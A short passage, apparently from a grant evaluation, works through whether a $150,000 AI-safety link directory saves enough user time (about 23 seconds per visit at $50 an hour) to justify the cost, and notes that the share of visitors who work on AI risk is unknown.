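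Suppose an hour of a user's time is worth $50. If AED spent the $150,000 in one year, it would need to save users a total of 3,000 hours to break even, or 6,000 hours at $25 an hour. If October 2025 was a typical month, the site gets about 466,000 visits a year, so 3,000 hours is about 23 seconds per visit. It's easy to believe that a good directory saves that much.

But to SFF, saving someone time matters only if that person goes on to do something useful about AI risk. If one visit in ten comes from such a person, each of those visits has to save almost four minutes. If it is one in a hundred, each has to save about 39 minutes, which is a lot for a list of links. Nobody has published the real proportion. Training programmes could easily supply part of the answer by asking the people they accept where they first heard of the programme.
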